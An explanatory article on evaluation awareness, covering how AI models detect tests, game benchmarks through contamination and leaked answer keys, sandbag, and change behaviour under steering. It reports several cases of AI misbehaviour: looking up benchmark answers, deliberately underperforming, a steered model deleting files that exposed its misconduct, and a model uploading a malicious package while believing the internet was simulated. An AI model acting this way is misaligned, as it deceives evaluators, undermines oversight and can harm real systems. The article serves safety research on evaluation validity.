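# Limiting what AI models can learn about their evaluators

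## What can a model learn about its evaluators, and how does that spoil a test?

An evaluation of an AI model is a systematic test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what harm it could cause. Developers, outside research groups and government institutes run evaluations both before and after a model's release. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let anyone compare models. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards to add.

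A tester who watches a model refuse to falsify a safety log at an invented company wants to know whether it would also refuse at a real one. In a 2025 web page on models that cheat in evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, used the term external validity for whether a result carries over to the world outside the study. A test loses external validity when the model, or the process that builds it, learns enough about the test to do well on it without being any better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count this among the main developments of the preceding year in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

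### Abilities, tendencies and misleading results

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do, such as whether it lies when an honest answer would mean failing a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar abilities and found that differences in their tendencies, such as in risk aversion, led to predictable differences in performance.

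A model may score too high on a capability test because it has found the answers. It may also score too low through sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability, possibly to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. Experiments often use a simpler form of sandbagging that doesn't require the model to plan. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team could train models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task once it received the password. Meeting that requirement shows that the model had a hidden ability, but not whether a model would hide an ability without such training.

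Propensity results can also mislead in both directions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A simulated bank robbery therefore doesn't by itself show that the model would rob a real bank.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Evaluation gaming is a change in a model's behaviour, or in how a developer optimises it, that makes a test result look better than the model's actual behaviour or ability warrants. Either can occur without the other. A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, and memorised answers can inflate a model's score even if it does not recognise the test.

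Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, told testers that it thought they were testing it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that examined the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic maintained that the model was safe, but took the behaviour as a sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. The model's remark shows that it was aware of being tested, but showing that it gamed the tests would require an experiment that changes what the model believes about its situation and checks whether its behaviour changes too.

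### Who does the learning

Three learners can exploit information about a test. One is the model during a single conversation. Its parameters stay fixed, so it can use only what it encounters in the conversation and what it learned in training, but that can be enough. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While working on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the question was oddly specific and had the many constraints typical of a benchmark. It guessed which benchmark it was, found the answer key and used it.

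The training process is also a learner. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores the model's outputs, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The algorithm strengthens whatever raised the score, including habits unrelated to the task, even if nobody intends any gaming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A developer who tries many training settings and keeps the one with the best test score runs a slower version of the same process.

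The company that chooses what to release can also learn from a test, even if no model changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let selected companies publish only their best result. Luck affects every score, and it probably raised the highest of the 27 considerably. Disguising the test from the model would not prevent this.

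### Four channels of information

**Scores returned to the developer.** For example, a team submits a model, sees its score, adjusts the model and submits again. The standard protection in machine learning is a holdout set, test data that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure the result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the score on this set is a valid estimate of the finished model's accuracy on new data from the same source because the model does not depend on the holdout data.

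The argument fails under adaptive reuse, when someone uses the same test again after earlier scores have influenced the next submission. The model then depends on the test through those scores. Simple statistical corrections for the number of attempts work only if a team fixes its full list of candidates before seeing any result. Dwork and colleagues give machine-learning competitions and the tuning of training settings as everyday examples of adaptive reuse.

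**Cues in the test itself.** A model can sometimes tell that it is being tested because a question is so contrived that no ordinary user would ask it. File names, invented companies and unusually tidy instructions can also be cues. Test environments sometimes give models access to the answers as well. NIST describes AI agents that searched a project's version history during SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and found information about the later state of the code. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and when it blocked the site that hosted many of them, performance fell by about 15%.

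**Documents and test questions in training data.** *Example: a model recites a test question it has not yet been given.* Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in training data. It inflates scores because the model can recall answers it should have worked out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, text prediction. After solving one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original, "examble". Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the benchmark.

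The same researchers recalculated each model's scores, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. The lower score is also an imperfect measure of its ability, since it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved unaided, and full credit for correct answers to leaked questions that the method missed. But two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points, so a high score does not require contamination.

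Keeping a test private helps less than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes by which information about answers can reach a model:

- The test question itself enters the training data.
- The source from which someone wrote the question enters it, such as a published medical case.
- The training data postdate the event that the model is supposed to predict.
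- The question is new but follows a pattern so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test.

Keeping a test set private prevents contamination only through exposure to the questions themselves. Angulo and colleagues deliberately exclude evaluation awareness and grader gaming from their list of contamination routes, because neither gives the model information about an answer. Both can still make the results of an uncontaminated test misleading.

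**Habits of graders, learned through reward.** Højmark and colleagues observed a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model answer 4 when the user had asked for an odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that favoured even outputs, and the model believed that the grader would reward an even number. The model learned about this particular grader from the prompt, but it had apparently learned to put a grader's preferences above the user's through reinforcement learning, because that tendency grew from earlier checkpoints to later ones in their main experiments.

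Habits of this kind can affect tests that played no part in training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The share of these tests in which o3's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call the broader pattern metagaming, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader wants.

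### How far off can a test be?

A small calculation shows how cues distort a propensity evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *q* when it classifies its situation as real use, and never when it classifies it as a test. It correctly classifies 80% of tests as tests (its hit rate) and wrongly classifies 20% of real uses as tests (its false-alarm rate).

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *q* when it treats an interaction as real use, and never otherwise. If it treats 20% of test interactions and 80% of real ones as real use, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2*q*, while the actual rate in real use is 0.8*q*. If *q* is 10%, testers report 2% and users encounter 8%, so the test understates the rate by a factor of four.

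With *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the measured rate is *q*(1 − *h*) and the real rate is *q*(1 − *f*). The difference between them is the test–deployment gap:

gap = *q*(1 − *f*) − *q*(1 − *h*) = *q* × (*h* − *f*)

Suspicion distorts the measurement only when the model can tell tests from real use, and current models do this much better than chance. A model that flags 80% of everything as a test, real uses included, has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its gap is zero. A bigger test doesn't remove the distortion, because ten thousand more runs would only estimate the wrong number, 0.2*q*, more precisely. The testers' 2% is consistent with the model above, but also with a much safer one that misbehaves 2% of the time everywhere and never suspects a test.

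Vishwarupe and colleagues proved a related result for scores that average over test-like and real-use conditions. One hypothetical model always shows a behaviour in tests and never in real use, while another shows it half the time in both. With equal numbers of each condition, both models average one half, yet the first has the largest possible gap between conditions and the second has none. An evaluator has to measure the two conditions separately to see the difference. This can matter a great deal when a safety decision rests on a threshold. In their illustration, a test finds scheming (covertly working against the developer's intentions) in 5% of cases, under a limit of 10%. If testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

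A real model may be less extreme than the one in the calculation, and still misbehave at some rate *r* when it detects a test. The gap is then (*q* − *r*) × (*h* − *f*). The first factor measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its belief, and the second measures how accurate that belief is. If either is zero, there is no gap. The same formula covers sandbagging if *q* and *r* are rates of success at a task instead of rates of misbehaviour.

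### Which remedies address which channel

The formula gives two ways to limit the effect of cues. Evaluators can reduce *h* − *f* by making tests resemble ordinary use, and developers can reduce *q* − *r* by training the model to behave the same whether or not it detects a test. This training is the main alternative to hiding information, and it would work even on a model that recognises every test.

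To limit what returned scores reveal, an evaluator can add random noise to them, give coarser answers or limit the number of submissions. Evaluators can calibrate the noise using differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one record in a dataset barely changes the probability of any published output. Economists have also used differential privacy to design rules that leave participants little to gain from gaming them. Choosing tests at random from a large pool makes it harder for a developer to know in advance which test to prepare for.

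Developers can limit contamination by filtering test material out of training data, and evaluators can keep questions private or write new ones. Graders' habits are harder to deal with, because a model can learn them from the graders used in training and use what it learned even on a private test. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, since the learning happens before the test. The developer would have to change what training rewards or use graders that don't resemble the evaluators'.

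## How well can models tell a test from ordinary use?

The size of a test–deployment gap depends partly on *h* − *f*, how much more often a model flags tests than real uses. When researchers asked the best models of early 2026 to judge whether conversations were tests, the models ranked a test as more likely to be one than a real conversation in nearly nine out of ten comparisons. Researchers are much less certain how often models make the distinction unprompted, because models don't always write it down.

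### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Outsiders can do this with any model they can query, including commercial models whose internals are secret. But a model that answers correctly might never consider whether it is being tested while it works, and asking may itself raise the suspicion. Some models recognise tests unprompted, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp.

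Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can search this text for remarks such as "this looks like a test", which are known as verbalised awareness. Models make these remarks without being asked a leading question, but they can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore treat verbalised awareness as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. They cite work by Apollo Research in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned evaluations less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good during training, models may stop making these remarks but still recognise tests.

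A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes text. Researchers run the model on test-like prompts and on prompts that resemble real use, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The score does not depend on the model's honesty or writing habits, but computing it requires access to the model's internals. A probe also shows only that the activations differ between the two groups, and they would differ even if the test prompts merely used different words. To learn whether the model uses this difference, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes, a technique called steering.

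### What an AUROC score means

Classification and probe studies usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random test transcript above a random real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two tests scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two real conversations scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The test scores higher in three of the four pairings of a test with a real conversation, so the AUROC is 0.75.

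A detector that answers only yes or no produces many ties, and each tie counts as half. Its AUROC then depends only on its hit rate and its false-alarm rate:

AUROC = (1 + *h* − *f*) / 2

The model in the earlier calculation, which flagged 80% of tests and 20% of real uses, has an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks cases from least to most test-like, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change it.

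### Asking models to classify transcripts

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) introduced the first dedicated benchmark of how well models can tell a test from ordinary use. The benchmark contains 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. On agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools over many steps, the highest score was 0.95.

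Li and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute revised the method for EvalDetectBench. Their collection has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The tests come from 29 benchmarks, which include software repair, hacking exercises and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. Most of the real agentic transcripts are coding sessions that users published, and the real chats come from public datasets and shared links.

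Twelve models acted as judges. For six of them, the researchers tried every combination of up to five questions from a pool of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts, and kept the combination that worked best for each judge. Seventeen of the 20 are more or less direct questions about whether the conversation was a test. The other three are indirect, such as whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. A transcript's score is the share of the judge's answers that point to a test.

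| Developer | Judge | Released | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 0.87 |
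| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | One open-weight model each | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

In each family of closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private), the newest model scored highest. Anthropic's increase is hard to interpret because Haiku is its line of small models and the two larger models came out in the same month. Google's is more convincing because it is between two generations of the same line, released eight months apart. All 12 judges date from March 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger models since, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

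If the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.89 would correspond to *h* − *f* of 0.52 and 0.78. A model that misbehaves in 10% of the interactions it classifies as real use, and never in the rest, would then misbehave between 5 and 8 percentage points more often in deployment than in tests, provided that it tells the two apart as well without being asked as it does when asked.

The judges also called real work a test in roughly half of their answers in a side experiment with two questions, where they gave real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5. They disagreed with one another too. One benchmark task asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 treated the grading as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 called the task practical because real work also gets reviewed.

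### Two errors in the measurement

A benchmark of this kind needs real conversations, which usually come from a mixture of models. Li and colleagues found that this mixture distorts the results. They had each of six models judge real coding sessions from all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. Which model produced the session explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, when in a fair comparison it should explain none.

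Different models attract different users, so the cause could have been the tasks. To check, the researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and the model's first reply, then had each judge replace that reply with its own. The share of variance linked to the original model fell by 63%. The ranking also reversed, and requests from Claude's users looked the most like tests once Claude's replies were removed. The main cause was therefore the style of the replies. Using the judge model to regenerate up to the last nine messages of a full conversation didn't remove the effect, which is a problem for testers who use that method to produce realistic transcripts.

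The researchers recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family. When there aren't enough of these, they adjust the scores statistically, which raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for the six closed models they checked. The table's figures don't include this adjustment, so they may be somewhat low.

The choice of questions caused the other error. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well and cheaply for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for six judges, no question appeared in all six sets. A question about who benefits from the interaction was useful for five judges but no better than chance for GPT-5.4. Choosing questions for each judge raised AUROC by up to 0.08, although three judges gained nothing. The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 is only 0.05, so a ranking of models by awareness can depend on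 which questions are used.

### Can the answers be trusted?

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test may make it suspect one. This wouldn't affect AUROC if suspicion rose equally for tests and real conversations, because their ranking would stay the same, but it could if the question raised suspicion mainly about ambiguous real conversations. Li and colleagues concede that their method can't measure this effect, because every version of it involves a question. This priming is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because a question about whether the exchange feels spontaneous, which doesn't mention tests, was among the most useful for four of the six judges.

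A model might also answer dishonestly. The researchers treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That holds only if the model is trying to answer correctly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have checked. A model that concealed its awareness would get a low score that was falsely reassuring. This objection matters most for low scores, because dishonesty could produce an AUROC near 0.5, but it is hard to see how it could produce 0.89.

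The weakest part of the evidence is the sample of real use. People who publish their coding sessions may not be typical users, and companies also send models a great deal of automated, repetitive work that could easily be mistaken for a test. Some of the labels are also debatable. Twenty of the 333 real conversations come from a set of Anthropic's red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers, so a judge that reasonably guesses one of these is a test is marked wrong. The format of a transcript is also a weak clue to its label. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts and 56% of the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test and every agentic session real would score about 0.60.

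Developers can avoid some of these problems because they have access to their own traffic and their models' internals. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results), Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage. This supports the findings from public transcripts.

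### Does awareness grow with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) concluded that awareness rises predictably with model size, which would let a developer forecast it before training a larger model. They studied 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging in size from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 203 contrasting prompts to build a probe for every layer of each model, then scored the probes on 400 items from an existing dataset about models' knowledge of their own situation. The best probe's distance from chance rose with model size along a power law, meaning that multiplying the size by a fixed factor multiplies that distance by another fixed factor.

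*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied much the same method to 11 models and found no such law. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it fell with each increase in size, from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters had the highest score, 0.873.

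The disagreement is partly about which models to count. Chaudhary and colleagues also saw no rise with size in Qwen 2.5, but they left it out of their main analysis because earlier work suggested that benchmark questions had contaminated its training data. Manek checked for signs that the models had trained on the 400 items. Given the first 60% of a question, no family came close to reproducing the rest, and the items were harder for the models to predict than similar text. These results weaken the reason for excluding Qwen, though the models may still have absorbed general discussion of AI testing. The other results are harder to compare because the two studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama, and most families in the earlier study contributed only one or two sizes, too few to reveal a dip at intermediate sizes.

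Both studies report each model's score at its best layer, and both chose that layer using the same 400 items that produced the score. This inflates every model's score a little, and probably inflates the scores of deep networks more, because they have more layers to choose from. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best layer was the first, where the probe measures activations before the network has combined information from different words. Its score of 0.754 therefore more likely reflects which words the prompts contain than any recognition of a test. Manek instead suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and so make it available earlier.

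Manek also asked the models directly, and their answers did not match the probe results. The small Llama model with the strongest probe signal classified 51% of the items correctly, which is close to guessing, and gave a usable answer to only 60% of them. The smallest Gemma model got 77% right and the largest 51%. Parameter count is a poor guide to awareness among these models. The evidence that awareness is increasing comes from newer frontier models, as measured by EvalDetectBench and reported by developers and outside testers.

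### Awareness in system cards and outside reviews

Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming and found it reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs. A year later, Apollo saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, the model's reasoning included the names of Apollo and METR, another testing group.

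Developers' counts have also risen, but they aren't easy to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training, on one family of test scenarios. It called the rate in Sonnet 5 significantly higher than in earlier models but found only modest effects on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model made about 30% more remarks about testing than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, so a count of remarks depends on how a model writes as well as on whether it recognises a test.

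OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a broader category, verbalised metagaming, meaning metagaming that appears in the model's written reasoning. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

A model's written reasoning does not always show that it suspects a test. Anthropic used tools that interpret activations to study transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. In about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts, it found signs that the model privately considered it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described Mythos 5 as having significant rates of awareness of being tested, which the model did not always verbalise. Tools that interpret activations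 also make mistakes. Some use a second model to describe the activations in words, and that model can invent details.

The most recent figure is for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2. For each transcript in an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal states, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness of being tested from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects that awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

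These numbers come from the system card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the card for confusing wording and incomplete results. Read plainly, the 43% covers only cases in which awareness shaped a choice, and the model may have recognised many more tests without acting on it. The figure also can't show what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The effect could be large. In a small, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark.

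## Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Models that remark on being tested usually behave well in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, that model rarely took a harmful action once it had remarked that a scenario looked like a test. This correlation doesn't show that recognising the test caused the good behaviour. When a scenario offers a model an unguarded chance to destroy evidence, the model can easily tell both that it's a test and that destroying the evidence is wrong, so it might have refused even without recognising the test.

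Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that suspecting a test can make a model comply with more harmful requests, even though the correlation seemed to suggest the opposite. They asked QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that reasons in writing, for phishing emails, disinformation and similar material. It carried out 16% of the requests when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% when it didn't. On a different set of harmful tasks, they altered the model's internals to make it more suspicious, and its compliance rose from 36% to 56%. They think the model complied less when it mentioned a test in the first experiment because the requests that aroused suspicion were more harmful.

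To measure the effect of recognition itself, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and keep the task the same. They can do this by giving the model information, editing its written reasoning or altering its activations. This estimates *q* − *r* in the formula for the test–deployment gap, where *q* is how often the model misbehaves when it believes the situation is real and *r* is how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is a test.

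### Telling the model, or editing its reasoning

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tried the simplest method, which is to tell the model what kind of situation it is in. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average. Adding a statement that the situation was real cut this to 12.2%, and adding a statement that a grader would assess the response cut it almost as much, to 13.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few mid-size models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

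If models just behaved better in tests, the "real" and "graded" statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps the "real" statement raised the stakes and the "graded" one raised the chance of getting caught. It's also possible that any extra sentence of this kind makes a model more cautious. The control experiment doesn't rule that out, because it used identical harmless prompts, which showed that the measurement was steady but didn't test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect.

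The same researchers gave one 8-billion-parameter model 2,587 harmful tasks, each in a real and a hypothetical version. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Almost all of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

Another weakness of prompts is that the model may not believe them. Real users seldom say that their situation is real, so telling the model this could itself look like a test.

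Editing the model's reasoning avoids this problem. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, described an experiment from Apollo's joint work with OpenAI. When the researchers deleted a mention of an evaluation from the model's reasoning and let it continue, covert misbehaviour increased. When they inserted such a mention into reasoning that had none, it decreased. The change was statistically clear but far from total. One possible reason, Hobbhahn said, is that deleting the visible words leaves some of the underlying awareness in place.

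### How a steering experiment works

Steering targets the underlying awareness directly. It changes the model's activations without changing a word of the prompt. Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5 show the basic procedure:

1. Write two prompts that differ in whether the model is in a test. One of Anthropic's pairs described an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and an AI having a conversation with a user.
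2. As for a linear probe, subtract the model's activations on one prompt from those on the other, here at the last token (a word or part of a word). This gives a direction, *v*, that roughly represents "this is a test".
3. Give the model a test scenario, and add a multiple of *v* to its activations *h* at every token: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. A positive α amplifies the idea of a test, and a negative α suppresses it.
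4. Adjust the size of α. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense.
5. Count the harmful actions with and without steering.
6. Repeat the experiment with random directions of the same strength.

The last step matters because any large change to a model's activations may damage its reasoning, and a damaged model may comply with requests it would normally refuse. If random directions cause as much misbehaviour as the test direction, the experiment provides no evidence about awareness.

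### Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse with awareness suppressed

Anthropic suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Four came from pairs of prompts and ten from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more specific components called features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The main test set had 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to do something seriously wrong.

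Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on testing in over 80% of the honeypots and took no harmful action in any of them. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the remarks less common. The rate of harmful actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective direction and was between zero and 5% with most of the others. Ten random features produced no harmful actions, although they reduced the remarks somewhat.

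The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so luck probably inflated it. But luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the random features produced no harmful actions in about a thousand runs. A more serious problem is that Anthropic matched the strength of the random features only to the ten autoencoder features, not to the four directions from prompt pairs. One of those four produced the most striking example, in which the steered model deleted files that would have exposed its misconduct. It wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for an unsteered model, and Anthropic acknowledged that steering might have degraded its reasoning. The unsteered model had refused to delete the files. It didn't mention a test, but unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to its refusal.

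The effect also depended on the scenario. Harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent on 50 tests of research sabotage, but stayed at zero on a set about financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any steering. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on such tests. It could account for a large part of the improvement on the honeypots, where the most effective direction brought Sonnet 4.5 most of the way back to Sonnet 4's rate.

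Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool anyone. It suspects that recognising a test just reminds the model of its ethical principles. When the model misbehaved under steering, it mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals. Whether the cause is deception or a reminder makes little difference to a tester, because a model that needs the reminder won't get it in real use.

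### The effect shrank in a later model

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary written on the day of release, reports that steering again reduced remarks about testing but this time had little effect on harmful behaviour.

A change in training may explain this. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its honeypots, which could teach a model to associate that kind of scenario with good behaviour. It instead trained Opus 4.5 on ordinary chats where the easy solution to a user's problem was unethical. The commentary tentatively suggests that, as a result, Opus 4.5's good behaviour depended less on thinking it was being tested.

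A more worrying explanation is that steering failed to remove the awareness. Opus 4.5 still remarked on testing in some steered runs. Anthropic steered only one layer in the middle of the network, and steering several might have removed more. Without a way to check what the steered model still recognised, the lack of an effect in Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence than the effect in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also found modest effects on behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5, so behaviour may still depend on recognising a test.

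### Awareness can also make behaviour worse

Abdelnabi and Salem used a more permanent method to steer three open-weight models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They found the 800 rows of each model's weights most aligned with the test direction and shifted them along it. They then gave each model 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript for Stanford University or for "Test University", and counted how often it made the requested tool call.

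| Model | Version of the task | Awareness suppressed | No steering | Awareness amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 29% | 36% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | Hypothetical | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 42% | 20% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Hypothetical | 68% | 38% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | Real | 9% | 12% | 28% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B | Hypothetical | 15% | 21% | 40% |

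All three models complied more often with the hypothetical version before any steering. In two of them, amplifying awareness increased harmful compliance and suppressing it reduced compliance, the opposite of what happened in Sonnet 4.5. Suppression made Qwen3 behave worse, as it did Sonnet 4.5, but amplification also made Qwen3 slightly worse. Both results would be expected if the edits were damaging the model's ability to refuse. The edits towards unawareness also used coefficients up to five times as large as the edits towards awareness, and Abdelnabi and Salem report no comparison with random directions for these results. The Qwen3 figures are therefore hard to interpret.

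Nayan and colleagues found that awareness could make a model behave worse. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers at once. This changed the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer by 7.5 percentage points, raising it when they steered towards "evaluation" and lowering it when they steered towards "deployment". Steering in random directions had no such effect.

These results need not conflict, because the belief "this is a test" usually combines two beliefs, that somebody is watching and that nothing is at stake. The first gives a model a reason to behave well, while the second removes a reason not to misbehave. In one of Abdelnabi and Salem's examples, an unmodified Qwen3 wrote a fake celebrity endorsement after reasoning that the request was hypothetical. In models like this, *r* is greater than *q*, the test–deployment gap is negative, and tests make the model look more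 dangerous than it is. The two effects can also cancel out within a suite of tests. If awareness lowers misbehaviour by 10 points in half the scenarios and raises it by 10 in the others, the average doesn't change.

### Treating real systems as simulated

A model that behaves worse when it thinks its situation is simulated is dangerous if it mistakes real use for a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that the internet it was using was simulated.

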